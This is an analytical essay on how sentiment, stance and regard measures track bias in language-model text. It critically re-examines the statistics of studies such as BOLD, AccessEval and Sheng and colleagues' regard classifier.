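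Tone can also distort a model's answer when the model is asked to judge stance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, took texts from three collections, including the tweets of Mohammad and colleagues, sorted them by tone, and had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge their stance. Both models leaned towards "support" when a text was positive and "against" when it was negative, more than the true stances justified. Telling the models that sentiment is a misleading clue made the measured bias worse in four of the six combinations of model and collection. The measure is a little crude, because it rises whenever a model handles some stance labels better than others, even if tone is not the reason. Still, there is no sign that the instruction worked. Both models are old now, and newer ones may well be less easily misled. Hartland, Braun and colleagues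 (2025), in *What You Say and How You Say It*, set out to examine the same problem in nine European languages, using texts on migration, gender and climate change.

### When tone is good enough

Defenders of sentiment tools can argue that a proxy need not be perfect. Bestvater and Monroe accept this for texts such as film reviews, where tone and stance correlate strongly. In such cases, they expect that using sentiment to measure stance will, at worst, slightly reduce accuracy and make effects look somewhat weaker, though still in the right direction.

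A little algebra shows how much weaker. Suppose every text is either for or against the target. Let p be the share of texts that are for it, a the share of those texts with a positive tone, and b the share of the opposing texts with a positive tone. Then

share of positive texts = b + (a − b) × p

If a and b are the same in two sets of texts, the gap in tone between the sets equals the gap in stance multiplied by (a − b). For film reviews, a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, so the two gaps are nearly equal. In the Women's March tweets, a was 0.78 and b was 0.19, so a 20-percentage-point difference in support would appear as a 12-point difference in tone. In the Kavanaugh tweets, a was 0.26 and b was 0.23, so the same difference in support would appear as a difference in tone of about half a point.

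Tone is a fair proxy for opinion when the texts are written mainly to judge the target and when supporters and critics write in different tones. It fails when both sides are angry or both are polite.

Comparisons between groups also require a and b to be the same for each group. Suppose that in the study of miners and teachers, 80% of the paragraphs about each group are sympathetic to it. Sympathetic paragraphs about teachers are positive 90% of the time, but sympathetic paragraphs about miners focus on damaged lungs and closed pits, so only 60% of them are positive. Of the unsympathetic paragraphs about either group, 10% are positive. The formula then gives 74% positive paragraphs for teachers and 50% for miners, a gap of 24 points even though the stance towards both groups is the same.

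A strong overall correlation is therefore not enough. Bestvater and Monroe advise anyone who uses a ready-made tool to label at least a small sample by hand and check how well the scores track what they want to measure. In a bias test, that sample has to include enough texts about each group to estimate a and b separately.

### From tweets to chatbot prose

All the counts so far come from things people wrote, mostly short and often angry posts on Twitter. The logical point also applies to generated text, because a chatbot can write all four sentences about the curfew. The warning about the word "sentiment" in a prompt applies too, because the request itself is ambiguous. The percentages don't carry over, because a and b depend on the writer, topic and style.

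Tone may be an even weaker guide to stance in a chatbot's answer. *DSIPA* (2026), a study of how to detect machine-written text, cites earlier findings that language models tend towards emotionally neutral output, especially after safety training. If a model writes in the same mild tone whichever side it takes, the gap in tone between favourable and unfavourable answers shrinks. A uniformly cheerful tone has the same effect. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o voted on transport policies for different communities and explained their choices. The explanations were positive in tone for every community, so tone couldn't help to distinguish agents with different preferences. The study reports no established causal link between tone and votes.

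Other features of generated text make stance easier to identify. A chatbot's answer will usually name the target because the user's question did, so the problem of tweets that never mention Clinton should be rarer. Models may also state a position more plainly than people do. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), human readers tried to identify the intended stance of 150 prompts from three sources. They scored 0.97 on prompts written by a language model and 0.84 on real ones. This result supports asking readers about stance, but it does not show that tone would have given the same answers.

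Replies need special care because what they express an opinion about may be in a different text. If a politician attacks a new tax and a chatbot answers "Well said, and thank you for speaking up", the reply is warm in tone but opposes the tax. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) therefore had models identify the position in a politician's post before responding to it.

Researchers can also define stance in a way that suits long, careful answers. *IssueBench* (2025), a large collection of prompts for testing bias in writing assistance, uses a five-point scale based on content. A text gets a 1 if it presents only the case for one side, a 2 if about 90% of it presents that case, and a 3 if it is neutral or ambivalent; 4 and 5 are the equivalents of 2 and 1 for the opposite side. Refusals have their own label. The definitions don't mention how warm or angry the text sounds. To choose a model to assign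 these labels, the study compared 13 language models on 500 hand-labelled chatbot responses. Labelling the same responses for tone as well would give two-by-two counts of tone and stance for generated text, like those Bestvater and Monroe have for tweets.

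## How does regard for a social group differ from sentiment?

A text can lower a group's standing without expressing an opinion or using emotional language. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave the language model GPT-2 the opening "The Black man worked as", and it continued with "a pimp for 15 years". They replaced "The Black man" with the placeholder "XYZ" and ran two popular sentiment tools on the result, and both labelled it neutral.

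Sheng and colleagues introduced the concept of regard to cover such cases. Regard describes whether a text causes people to perceive a group positively or negatively. This depends on the polarity of the wording, but also on whom the wording is about and what readers already think of pimps, judges or waitresses.

The same sentence can have opposite sentiment and regard. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard, because the happiness belongs to the friend. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard, because dying alone is sad but is no reason to think less of a kind man.

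Regard also differs from stance. A charity's appeal might mention that most of the homeless men it helps are addicts with prison records. The appeal supports the men, but some readers will think worse of them after reading it.

### How people labelled the sentences

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings. Five are what they call respect contexts, such as "XYZ was known for" and "XYZ was described as", which lead to a description of someone's reputation. The other five are occupation contexts, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ earned money by", which lead to a description of someone's job. They replaced XYZ with a reference to a woman, a man, a Black person, a White person, a gay person or a straight person, which gave 60 prompts, and had language models complete them.

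For each prompt, they picked three completions that VADER scored as positive and three that it scored as negative, 360 in all. They then put "XYZ" back in place of the group so that the labellers wouldn't know whom each sentence described. Three people labelled each sentence, once for sentiment and once for regard.

Annotators rated regard by how a sentence about a person, XYZ, would affect most people's view of that person. Describing XYZ as a doctor counts as positive, as an escort counts as negative, and as a waitress has no impact. "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor" also has no impact, because the murder happened to XYZ and is not a characteristic of XYZ. By the same reasoning, being fired usually lowers regard, but being laid off does not.

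Labellers could also call a sentence mixed or say it made no sense. Sheng and colleagues kept the 302 sentences that a majority labelled positive, negative or neutral. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Among the three main labels, kappa was 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment, so people judged regard at least as consistently as sentiment.

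### Why occupations are harder

The next table gives Spearman's rank correlations for the labelled sentences. A value of 1 means two measures rank the sentences in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Respect | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

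Squaring the correlation between two rankings gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. In the respect sentences, human judgments of tone account for about 90% of the variation in regard, so tone and regard are nearly the same. In the occupation sentences, human judgments of tone account for about half. VADER's scores account for 48% of the variation in regard in the respect sentences and 29% in the occupation sentences.

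VADER can get regard wrong by misreading the tone, or by reading the tone correctly when it differs from the regard. If these errors are unrelated, the bottom row of the table should be roughly the product of the two rows above it. The products are 0.74 and 0.50, fairly close to the actual 0.69 and 0.54. For respect sentences, most of the loss comes from VADER misreading tone, so a better sentiment tool would help a lot. For occupation sentences, even a tool that matched the human sentiment labels perfectly would reach only 0.70.

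Sheng and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary. People describe a reputation with adjectives such as "bright" or "helpful", which convey both tone and judgment, but they usually state a job in neutral words. The wording of "XYZ worked as a judge" and "XYZ worked as a waitress" doesn't show which job has more prestige, so a program needs information about how society ranks them.

### What the choice of sentences does to the correlations

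Sheng and colleagues used VADER to choose the sentences because they wanted a varied and roughly balanced set. But choosing sentences with clearly positive or negative scores tends to inflate correlations, because it leaves out the middle of the scale, where sentences give the tool the least evidence.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences about people's jobs, and VADER scores 200 as positive, 200 as negative and 600 as neutral. Of the positive sentences, 80% raise regard and the rest lower it. Of the negative sentences, 80% lower regard and the rest raise it. The neutral sentences are split evenly between raising and lowering regard. The correlation between VADER and regard is 0.38 across all 1,000 sentences, but a researcher who looks only at the 400 positive and negative sentences would find a correlation of 0.60.

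For example, the sentence about the pimp was one of the reasons for inventing regard, but it could not enter the sample because VADER scores it as neutral. Dropping the 58 sentences without a clear label probably raised the correlations further, since some of them were mixed cases that are hard for any tool. VADER therefore probably tracks regard less well in ordinary generated text than the table suggests. This strengthens the case that sentiment is a poor substitute for regard, at least for occupations, although the exact figures don't apply to such text.

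### A classifier trained on 212 sentences

Asking people to judge every text is expensive, so Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict regard. They fine-tuned BERT on 212 of the 302 sentences, used 60 for development, and tested on the remaining 30. The classifier got 78% of the respect sentences and 79% of the occupation sentences right, averaged over five training runs. That was more than 20 percentage points better than the other methods they tried, including using a sentiment tool's output as if it were regard.

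The classifier's 79% accuracy is a rough estimate because the test had only 30 sentences. It corresponds to about 24 correct answers, for which the usual 95% interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The classifier is clearly better than guessing, since always answering "neutral" would have been right for 11 of the 30. The separate figures for respect and occupation are even less certain. If each is based on 15 sentences, the interval runs from about 55% to 93%, which is too wide to show that the classifier handles occupation as well as respect.

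Since December 2020, the project's online repository, *nlg-bias* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), has offered an improved classifier trained on about 1,700 sentences. It scored 84% on a new test set and 87% on the old one. The better of the two earlier versions scored 80% on the old set, a difference of two sentences.

In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) looked for strings of odd words that made GPT-2 write more or less favourably about a group when placed before a prompt. They then had people label the regard of 2,400 of the resulting texts, which were about the same six groups. They averaged the scores for each group under each of four conditions, and the classifier's averages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human averages.

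That correlation rests on only 24 pairs of averages, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.86. Averages also usually agree better than scores for single texts, because random errors partly cancel. The odd strings were meant to push regard up or down, which makes the differences easier to detect. The human standard was noisy, though, with chance-corrected agreement between pairs of labellers of 0.40 over all the labels and 0.53 over the three main ones.

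In a further check on 200 replies from DialoGPT, an early chatbot model, the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human labels, while the labellers' own labels had a correlation of 0.71 with one another. This is the most encouraging result for the classifier, because it agreed with people almost as closely as they agreed with each other.

The same experiment shows how easily researchers can overstate the evidence for a gap in regard. The average score was 0.30 for 2,000 replies about people with typically Black names and 0.37 for 2,000 about people with typically White names. Sheng and colleagues estimated how large a gap chance would produce by shuffling the names into two random sets 100 times. The resulting gaps had a standard deviation of 0.03. They report a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the result and zero, of 22.7, but the observed gap of 0.07 is only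 about 2.3 standard deviations from zero. They seem to have also divided the standard deviation by the square root of the number of shuffles. Chance would produce a gap that large about twice in 100 tries, so the result is fair evidence of a difference, but far from the near certainty that 22.7 implies.

### What regard leaves out

Suppose a model nearly always continues "The woman worked as" with "a nurse" and "The man worked as" with "a doctor". Most people respect both jobs, so both sets of sentences would get positive regard, and the gap in regard between women and men would be close to zero even though the model assigns jobs by gender. Regard can detect a difference in status, such as between a judge and a pimp, but not a difference in kind between two respected jobs. To find stereotyped job assignment, a researcher has to count how often each group gets each job.

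A compliment can also express a stereotype. Psychologists who use the stereotype content model describe stereotypes on two scales, warmth and competence, and a group can be seen as high on one and low on the other. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) applied these scales and VADER to the output of models that describe images. VADER's scores were independent of both scales, so a positive sentence did not necessarily present its subject as warm or competent. The study also suggests that training models to avoid a negative tone may improve their sentiment scores whether or not it changes the stereotypes.

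Regard has a similar weakness because it also uses a single scale. "XYZ was a sweet old man who needed help with everything" describes XYZ as both likeable and helpless. Labellers would probably call it mixed, and sentences labelled mixed were among those that Sheng and colleagues left out of the original classifier. Later versions put mixed sentences in a fourth category called "other", where they don't count for or against the group.

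In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) ask a model to describe an imagined member of a group, then find the words that distinguish these descriptions from descriptions of people in groups that society treats as the default. The method works whether or not the words are kind. In the study of miners and teachers, it might pick out "proud", "resilient" and "hard-working" as typical of the miners. These compliments would raise the miners' sentiment and regard scores, but describing every miner as proud and resilient across 200 paragraphs is stereotyping.

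This method revealed tropes such as the hypersexualization of women from minorities. *Marked Personas* also reports that descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained more stereotypes than descriptions that people wrote from the same prompts. However, the method finds differences without showing which are harmful. It would also pick out "pit" and "colliery", so somebody has to judge that these words are harmless and that repeated use of "resilient" may not be.

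Another objection is that regard scores include society's prejudices. Labellers are told to answer as most people would, so a job or habit that most people look down on counts as negative even if they are wrong to do so. Sheng and colleagues could fairly reply that this is the purpose of the measure. If a model keeps linking one group with despised occupations, the harm comes from what readers actually think of those occupations, whether or not they should.

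That defence works less well for prejudices that the labellers don't notice. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), which also used paid online workers to rate regard, warns that a worker may not understand what harms a community they don't belong to. A label that "most people" would agree with can miss an insult that only members of the group recognize.

Replacing the group's name with "XYZ" stops labellers from marking a sentence down because they dislike the group. But it also makes regard harder to judge, because some sentences mean different things depending on whom they describe. "XYZ was known for being good with money" is a compliment when said of a bank clerk, but repeats an antisemitic stereotype when said of a Jewish person. With the group hidden, labellers give both sentences the same positive label.

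The opposite error can occur if a researcher leaves the group's name in the text, because the name itself may affect the classifier's output. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a study of hate speech classifiers, treats this as a question of measurement invariance, which means that the classifier measures the same thing for each group. A researcher has to establish this before comparing groups. The study tests it by changing the identity in a sentence and keeping everything else the same.

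Replacing the classifier with an LLM judge does not remove the prejudice either. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) used one to score bias linked to dialect. It warns that the judge may reproduce stereotypes like those under study and treats the scores as rough indicators.

### From six groups to hundreds

Researchers now use the classifier on text very different from the sentences it was trained on, partly because it is convenient. Hugging Face offers a ready-made version that takes a few lines of code to run and returns probabilities for positive, negative, neutral and other. The sample output in its documentation, *Measurement Card for Regard*, gives some reason to doubt the classifier's accuracy. "xyz are described as mean" gets a 95% probability of being neutral, while "xyz are thought of as being too ambitious" gets a 97%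 probability of being negative, though most readers would think being mean is worse.

Esiobu and colleagues expanded the original 60 prompts to 214,460 by inserting more than 700 identity terms, as in "The Catholic grandmother worked as". They gave these to several families of models and compared how often each term led to negative regard. For every model, at least one Hispanic or Latino term was among the five racial or ethnic terms with the most negative regard. But for Meta's OPT-175B, "Latina" was among the five worst terms and "Latine", a gender-neutral word for people of Latin American origin, was among the five best. Compound names such as "Alaska Native" also tended to get less negative regard than single words such as "Black", so results like these may depend as much on the word as on the group.

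They also collected human ratings, which partly supported the classifier. When they changed how GPT-2 picked its words to suppress biased text, both the classifier's scores and the human ratings showed less negative regard. The evidence for BlenderBot 3, Meta's 2022 chatbot, was less clear. With the same technique, the share of groups that the automatic score flagged for too much negative regard rose from 79% to 95% on the enlarged set of prompts, but the human ratings suggested that bias had fallen.

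### Regard in answers about disability

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) examined how chatbots answer questions that mention a disability. They generated the questions with a language model and checked them by hand. This gave 234 neutral questions, such as "How do I plan for an emergency fund?", each paired with nine versions that mention different kinds of disability, such as "as a person with speech impairments". They put the questions to 21 models and scored the answers with VADER, the regard classifier and an LLM judge that rated relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

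Panda and colleagues' main result is the share of pairs in which the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% worse. For regard, this share ranged from 47% for Qwen2.5-7B to 61% for Phi-4, with GPT-4o at 57%. If mentioning a disability made no difference, random variation would make nearly half of the answers worse and nearly half better. A share of 47% is therefore no sign of bias by itself, and 57% or 61% is moderately above what chance would produce. However, they also report a statistically significant drop in the regard score for every model, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

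The shares also don't measure the size of the change. The study's formula counts an answer as worse whether its probability of negative regard rises from 0.020 to 0.021 or from 0.02 to 0.90.

A bigger concern is that it is unclear what regard means in these answers. The original labellers judged single sentences about XYZ's character or job. An answer about emergency funds may be several hundred words of advice on savings accounts, with almost no statements about disabled people. The classifier still divides its probability among its four labels. It may also process only part of the answer, because the code that Hugging Face provides cuts off texts that are too long for the classifier. BERT can process at most 512 tokens, while *AccessEval* allowed answers of up to 1,048.

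The results for the six subject areas add to this concern. The table shows the share of pairs that got worse on each measure.

| Subject of the question | Worse regard | Worse VADER score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 62.8% | 47.4% |
| Technology | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| Media | 59.6% | 52.2% |
| Healthcare | 51.3% | 56.2% |
| Education | 50.8% | 58.8% |
| Hospitality | 49.6% | 65.6% |

The two columns are in exactly opposite order. This suggests that the subject matter affects at least one of the measures, and that they don't both show how badly models treat disabled people. The measures agree better on types of disability. Both give high shares for mobility and hearing impairments and their lowest share for mental health and behavioural disorders.

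Panda and colleagues note that their three measures do not correlate and conclude that bias takes several distinct forms. That may be right, but a measure that is mostly noise on long answers would also fail to correlate with the others. Human labels of regard could help distinguish the two explanations. The study's human ratings of 1,200 answers agree well with the LLM judge, but they cover the quality of the advice, not regard.

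### Subtracting the regard score of a reference text

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked whether models respond differently to users who state their race or nationality than to users whose dialect suggests it. Some prompts included a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while in others the request was written in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The models were always told to write one sentence continuing an opening from BOLD, the Wikipedia-based collection. Two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, produced over 24,000 responses.

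Some openings lead to unpleasant facts whatever the model does. Haq and Saldías therefore took the classifier's probability of negative regard for the response and subtracted the probability for the original Wikipedia text. If the response gets 0.40 and the Wikipedia text gets 0.55, the result is -0.15, so the response scored as less negative than the original.

This is a sensible way to compare subjects. It prevents a model from looking hostile to a religion merely because the Wikipedia article describes a massacre. It does much less for comparisons between users. If two users' responses have scores A and B and the same reference text has score R, the difference between them is

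(A − R) − (B − R) = A − B

The reference score cancels out of the comparison, so subtracting it cannot correct any error there. If a dialect prompt makes the model write more bluntly and the classifier scores bluntness as disrespect, the whole error remains.

The differences between users were also tiny. Compared with responses to White users, responses to users who said they were Black had 0.005 less relative negative regard, and responses to those who said they were Singaporean had 0.008 less. When dialect was the only clue, the differences reversed: responses had 0.006 more for African American English and 0.016 more for Singlish. A difference of 0.005 is equivalent to one response in 200 changing from certainly not negative to certainly negative. With so many responses, such a difference can be statistically significant, but a classifier that gets perhaps one sentence in five wrong could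 easily produce it by making slightly more errors on one kind of response.

Refusals may also have contributed. The study did not score regard in responses where Gemma refused the task, and Gemma refused much more often when the user claimed to be Black. If it refused mainly on sensitive subjects, the remaining responses to those users would look milder.

Haq and Saldías checked a sample of 504 responses by hand, but only to test their method of detecting refusals. They acknowledge that the regard classifier may miss nuances of dialect and context, and they recommend human evaluation. The sentences they scored are about the subjects of the BOLD openings, which came from the topics of gender, race, religion and politics. The scores therefore measure how negatively the models wrote about those subjects, not regard for the user.

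Haq and Saldías interpret the higher scores for dialect users as a loss of "sanitization", and one of their examples shows why the scores are hard to interpret as harm. When asked about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman, the models mostly gave vague answers to users who said they were Black or Singaporean, mentioning "legal trouble" or the misuse of campaign funds. They told users who wrote in dialect that he was convicted in 2013 and served time in prison, which is worse for his reputation but more informative.

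## Do the scores agree with human readers and with one another?

A difference of half a percentage point between two dialects is worth explaining only if the tool that measured it makes very few errors. Researchers can estimate how often the tool errs by comparing its scores with human labels, a second tool's scores and scores from repeated runs.

### VADER against paid readers

For their bias test BOLD, Dhamala and colleagues checked VADER against human labels on a random sample of 1,960 texts about actors and actresses, some from Wikipedia and the rest from GPT-2 and other language models of the time. They hid the names and had at least three paid online workers label each text as positive, neutral or negative. They then compared the majority label with VADER's, using the cut-offs of ±0.5.

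VADER gave the same label as the workers to 80.6% of the texts, and the rank correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.52. Dhamala and colleagues conclude that their automatic measures are "a good approximation of human annotations", but the results for the separate labels are much weaker. VADER identified only 56% of the texts that the workers called positive and 53% of those they called negative (its recall). The workers agreed with only 46% of VADER's negative labels (its precision).

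The overall figure looks good because most of the texts were neutral, and the published results show how many. Overall accuracy is the average of the three recall figures, weighted by the share of texts that people gave each label. Dhamala and colleagues averaged the three precision figures with the same weights and got 80.4%. If P, N and G are the shares of texts that people called positive, neutral and negative, then

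0.564 P + 0.887 N + 0.531 G = 0.806

0.642 P + 0.869 N + 0.464 G = 0.804

P + N + G = 1

The solution is about 19% positive, 76% neutral and 5% negative. Dividing the number of correct labels by the precision gives the number of texts VADER put under each label. The table shows the results per 1,000 texts.

| Label | Human readers | VADER | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 194 | 170 | 109 |
| Neutral | 755 | 771 | 670 |
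| Negative | 51 | 59 | 27 |

A program that answered "neutral" every time would have matched the human readers on about 76% of the texts, so VADER's 80.6% is only about five points better. Cohen's kappa, a relative of the Fleiss' kappa used for the regard labels, allows for agreement by chance. Two labellers who assigned labels at random, but in the same proportions as the readers and VADER, would agree on 62% of the texts. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the tool covers:

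kappa = (0.806 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.49

VADER's agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. Its totals are more accurate than its individual labels because the texts it wrongly labels negative roughly offset the negative texts it misses. A researcher who only wants the share of negative texts in a large collection like this one would get 5.9% instead of 5.1%, a tolerable error.

Comparisons between groups are less reliable. Dhamala and colleagues found negative sentiment in 6.9% of texts about actors and 4.7% of texts about actresses, and took this as a bias against men. In the validation sample, VADER wrongly labelled about 3.3% of the non-negative texts as negative. It might make this error more often for actors if, for example, they had appeared in more films with "war" or "kill" in the title. If the error rate were 4.4% for actors and 2.2% for actresses, the errors alone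 could produce the whole gap. The published error rates combine both sexes, so readers can't use them to rule this out.

Other studies of generated text found closer agreement. VADER's scores correlated with human judgments of tone at 0.78 and 0.71 in the sentences Sheng and colleagues used, though their method of choosing sentences probably inflated both figures.

Huang and colleagues had people rate 100 randomly generated sentences. The correlation with these ratings was 0.79 for a BERT classifier, 0.75 for Google's commercial tool and 0.67 for the simple count of opinion words. On film reviews, the classifier had been right 93% of the time and the word count 70%. The classifier seems to outperform the word count on generated text too, although 100 sentences are too few to be sure by how much.

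They also checked a comparison between groups, which is more informative because a tool can label single texts fairly well and still get the gap between groups wrong. They had trained a version of their language model to write in a similar tone about different occupations and countries, and their sentiment tools showed that this had worked. People then rated 50 sentences about a designer and 50 about an accountant from each version. The distance between the ratings for the two occupations was 0.333 for the original model and 0.056 for the retrained one. For Libya and Iceland, it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. The human ratings confirmed the improvement, but for only two pairs of sentence openings.

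### Four classifiers on Moltbook

A fine-tuned classifier should do better than VADER, which is an old tool. Ben chaabane and colleagues tried four classifiers on their 300 hand-labelled Moltbook records and found that the size of the improvement depends heavily on the classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| tabularisai multilingual BERT | 39% | 0.11 |
| clapAI ModernBERT | 56% | 0.34 |
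| CardiffNLP Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa | 62% | 0.43 |
| CardiffNLP Twitter-RoBERTa | 84% | 0.76 |

All four are ready-made classifiers built in broadly the same way, and the best two come from the same research group. A researcher who chose among them by description could easily have picked one that did hardly better than guessing.

Ben Chaabane and colleagues chose the best of four tools using the same 300 records on which they reported its accuracy. This tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, because the top tool has often been a little lucky. Here the effect must be small, because luck could not plausibly explain a 22-point lead over the runner-up. Sampling error alone puts the winner's accuracy between about 79% and 88%. If all four tools had scored between 80% and 84%, the study would have needed a second set of labelled records.

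A more serious problem is that the 300 records do not resemble the archive. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from each tool's accuracy and kappa, is about one third for all four tools, which is what we would expect if people had labelled roughly equal numbers of records positive, neutral and negative. In the full archive, the winning classifier labelled 80% of posts neutral, 12% positive and 8% negative.

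An accuracy of 84% on a balanced sample may therefore be weak evidence that the posts labeled negative really are negative. Suppose the classifier labels 84% of each kind of text correctly and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong labels. It would then label 8% of all neutral and positive posts negative. This would account for every negative label in the archive, even if no agent had written a negative post.

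The real false positive rate on neutral posts is probably lower, because an ordinary status report is easier to label than the texts in a balanced sample. But the study's main results depend on this rate. Ben Chaabane and colleagues report that posts labeled negative attract 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. They acknowledge that their conclusions about whether replies recover from negativity are sensitive to the choice of classifier. To find out how often the negative label is wrong, someone would have to check a few hundred posts drawn at random from those the classifier labeled negative.

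The two validations also show why accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare. VADER was 81% accurate on BOLD and the classifier was 84% accurate on Moltbook, but always answering "neutral" would have scored 76% on BOLD and about 33% on Moltbook. The kappas, 0.49 for VADER and 0.76 for the classifier, give a better idea of the difference between the two results.

### How consistent are the human labels?

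A tool can disagree with a reader because the tool is wrong or because the text is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) separates these cases for LLM judges, using texts from 14 studies that three people had labelled. The researchers sorted the texts by whether two of the people agreed, then compared the labels from 13 language models with the third person's. In the studies where people were fairly consistent, the models' average agreement with the third person was about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed and 0.66 on texts where they disagreed.

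A validation that leaves out disputed texts will therefore make a tool look better than it is. The effect is probably slight in BOLD, because Dhamala and colleagues kept every text with a majority label. With three readers and three labels, they lost only the texts to which each reader gave a different label. The effect would be larger in a study that kept only unanimous labels. Chatbot prose may contain many disputed texts, because readers can reasonably label a balanced answer "neutral", "positive" or "negative".

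Even trained readers can disagree about whether a text is evaluative. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a senior researcher and linguists in training labelled evaluative language. They agreed most on whether a text was evaluative, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure much like kappa) of 0.38. For judgments of people's behaviour, alpha was at most 0.19.

The language models in that study agreed with the senior researcher more closely than the trainees did in every category. The models are therefore better labellers than the trainees if the senior researcher is the standard, but they may look poor if the trainees are. A study that reports "agreement with human labels" should also report who the people were, what they had to judge and how well they agreed with one another. An accuracy of 80% is close to the best possible result when readers agree on 82% of texts, but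 disappointing when they agree on 98%.

### Letting several tools vote

Researchers who distrust any single tool sometimes run several and take the majority label. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, did this for 297,600 responses from ten Chinese language models to test whether models write more warmly after "We are" than after "They are". Two commercial sentiment tools, from Aliyun and Baidu, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 each labelled every response. When all three labels differed, the researchers used DeepSeek's.

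Three of the researchers labelled 200 randomly chosen sentences, discussing each one until they agreed. The vote matched their label on 167 sentences (83.5%). With a sample of that size, the true figure could be from about 78% to 88%. Liu and colleagues call this a reliability check, not a gold standard, and take their results to show only the direction of differences between conditions.

That caution is appropriate because many of the differences are small. The odds of a positive response were often only 1.0 to 1.2 times as high after "We" as after "They". If 30% of the responses about "them" are positive, an odds ratio of 1.2 means 34% of those about "us" are. The vote mislabels about 16% of sentences. Errors that are equally common in both conditions would mostly shrink a 4-point gap, but errors that are more common in one could create or reverse it. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the ten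 models studied, so it labelled its own responses and broke ties in the vote on them.

If three tools are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. In practice, tools tend to fail on the same texts, so voting helps less, and two bad tools can outvote a good one.

Obaidi, Holm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitations of Combining Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting*, tested three sentiment tools on messages written by software developers. When trained and tested on the same kind of text, the tools agreed well, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.84. A vote among the three was one or two percentage points more accurate than the best single tool on four of the five collections of messages, and no better on the fifth.

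They then tested tools on kinds of text that were new to those tools. In the first of two experiments, agreement between the tools fell to kappas of 0.14 to 0.42. Across both experiments, the vote beat the best single tool in only 2 of 20 runs. On mobile app reviews, for instance, one tool alone was right 77% of the time, while no vote in the first experiment was right more than 62% of the time.

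After training on comments from JIRA, a system for tracking software problems, the worst tool in that experiment was right on 88% of such comments but only 25% of the app reviews. In JIRA, 77% of the comments were neutral, compared with 7% of the app reviews. A tool trained to label most text neutral will do well on the JIRA comments and terribly on the app reviews.

Ready-made tools face the same difficulty with chatbot prose, because few developers trained their tools on it. Taking a vote among several tools is still a reasonable precaution for someone who has no labelled texts and can't tell which tool is best. Anyone who has labelled 200 texts can check which tool does best on them, and Obaidi and colleagues' results suggest that using that tool alone will usually work at least as well as the vote.

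### Opposite verdicts on the same texts

Even without human labels, two tools meant to measure the same thing should at least agree about which group fares better. Akyürek and colleagues tested this on text generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They used two sets of sentence openings, the Wikipedia-based ones from BOLD and simple templates such as "The woman is the most". For each measure, they divided the average score for texts about women by the average for texts about men. The table gives the results for continuations of ten tokens.

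| Measure | BOLD openings | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, VADER | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Regard | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity, Detoxify | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Toxicity, Perspective API | 0.85 | 1.30 |

A sentiment or regard ratio above 1 favours women. Toxicity tools estimate how rude or abusive a text is, so a toxicity ratio above 1 is worse for women.

On the BOLD openings, GPT-3's texts about women score noticeably more positive with VADER, while DistilBERT shows no real difference. On the templates, VADER shows no real difference and DistilBERT shows a large one. The regard classifier shows almost no difference on either set. One toxicity tool rates the BOLD texts about women 83% more toxic, and the other rates them 15% less toxic. With GPT-2, the gap between the sentiment tools was smaller, 1.03 against 0.94, but they still pointed in opposite directions.

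BOLD's results show a similar conflict between tone and regard. Across all its sources, negative sentiment was more common in texts about actors than in texts about actresses. But the regard classifier found negative regard in 33% of GPT-2's texts about actresses, compared with 28% of those about actors.

One of the models in the comparison by Akyürek and colleagues may not be a sentiment classifier. They describe it as DistilBERT fine-tuned for sentiment on SQuAD, and their footnote links to a DistilBERT model trained on that collection. But SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the linked model was trained to find answers in a passage, not to label sentiment. They may have used a proper sentiment classifier and described it wrongly, since a popular one is also a version of DistilBERT. If they did use the linked model, its column contains no information about sentiment.

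The other flaw is the use of a ratio. VADER's scores run from -1 to +1, so a group's average can be close to zero, and dividing by it can produce an extreme ratio. Averages of 0.50 and 0.40 give the same ratio, 1.25, as averages of 0.05 and 0.04, although the second gap is a tenth the size. If the average is -0.2 for women and -0.1 for men, the ratio is 2, which looks like a strong preference for women even though the texts about them are more negative. Subtracting one average from the other would avoid these problems.

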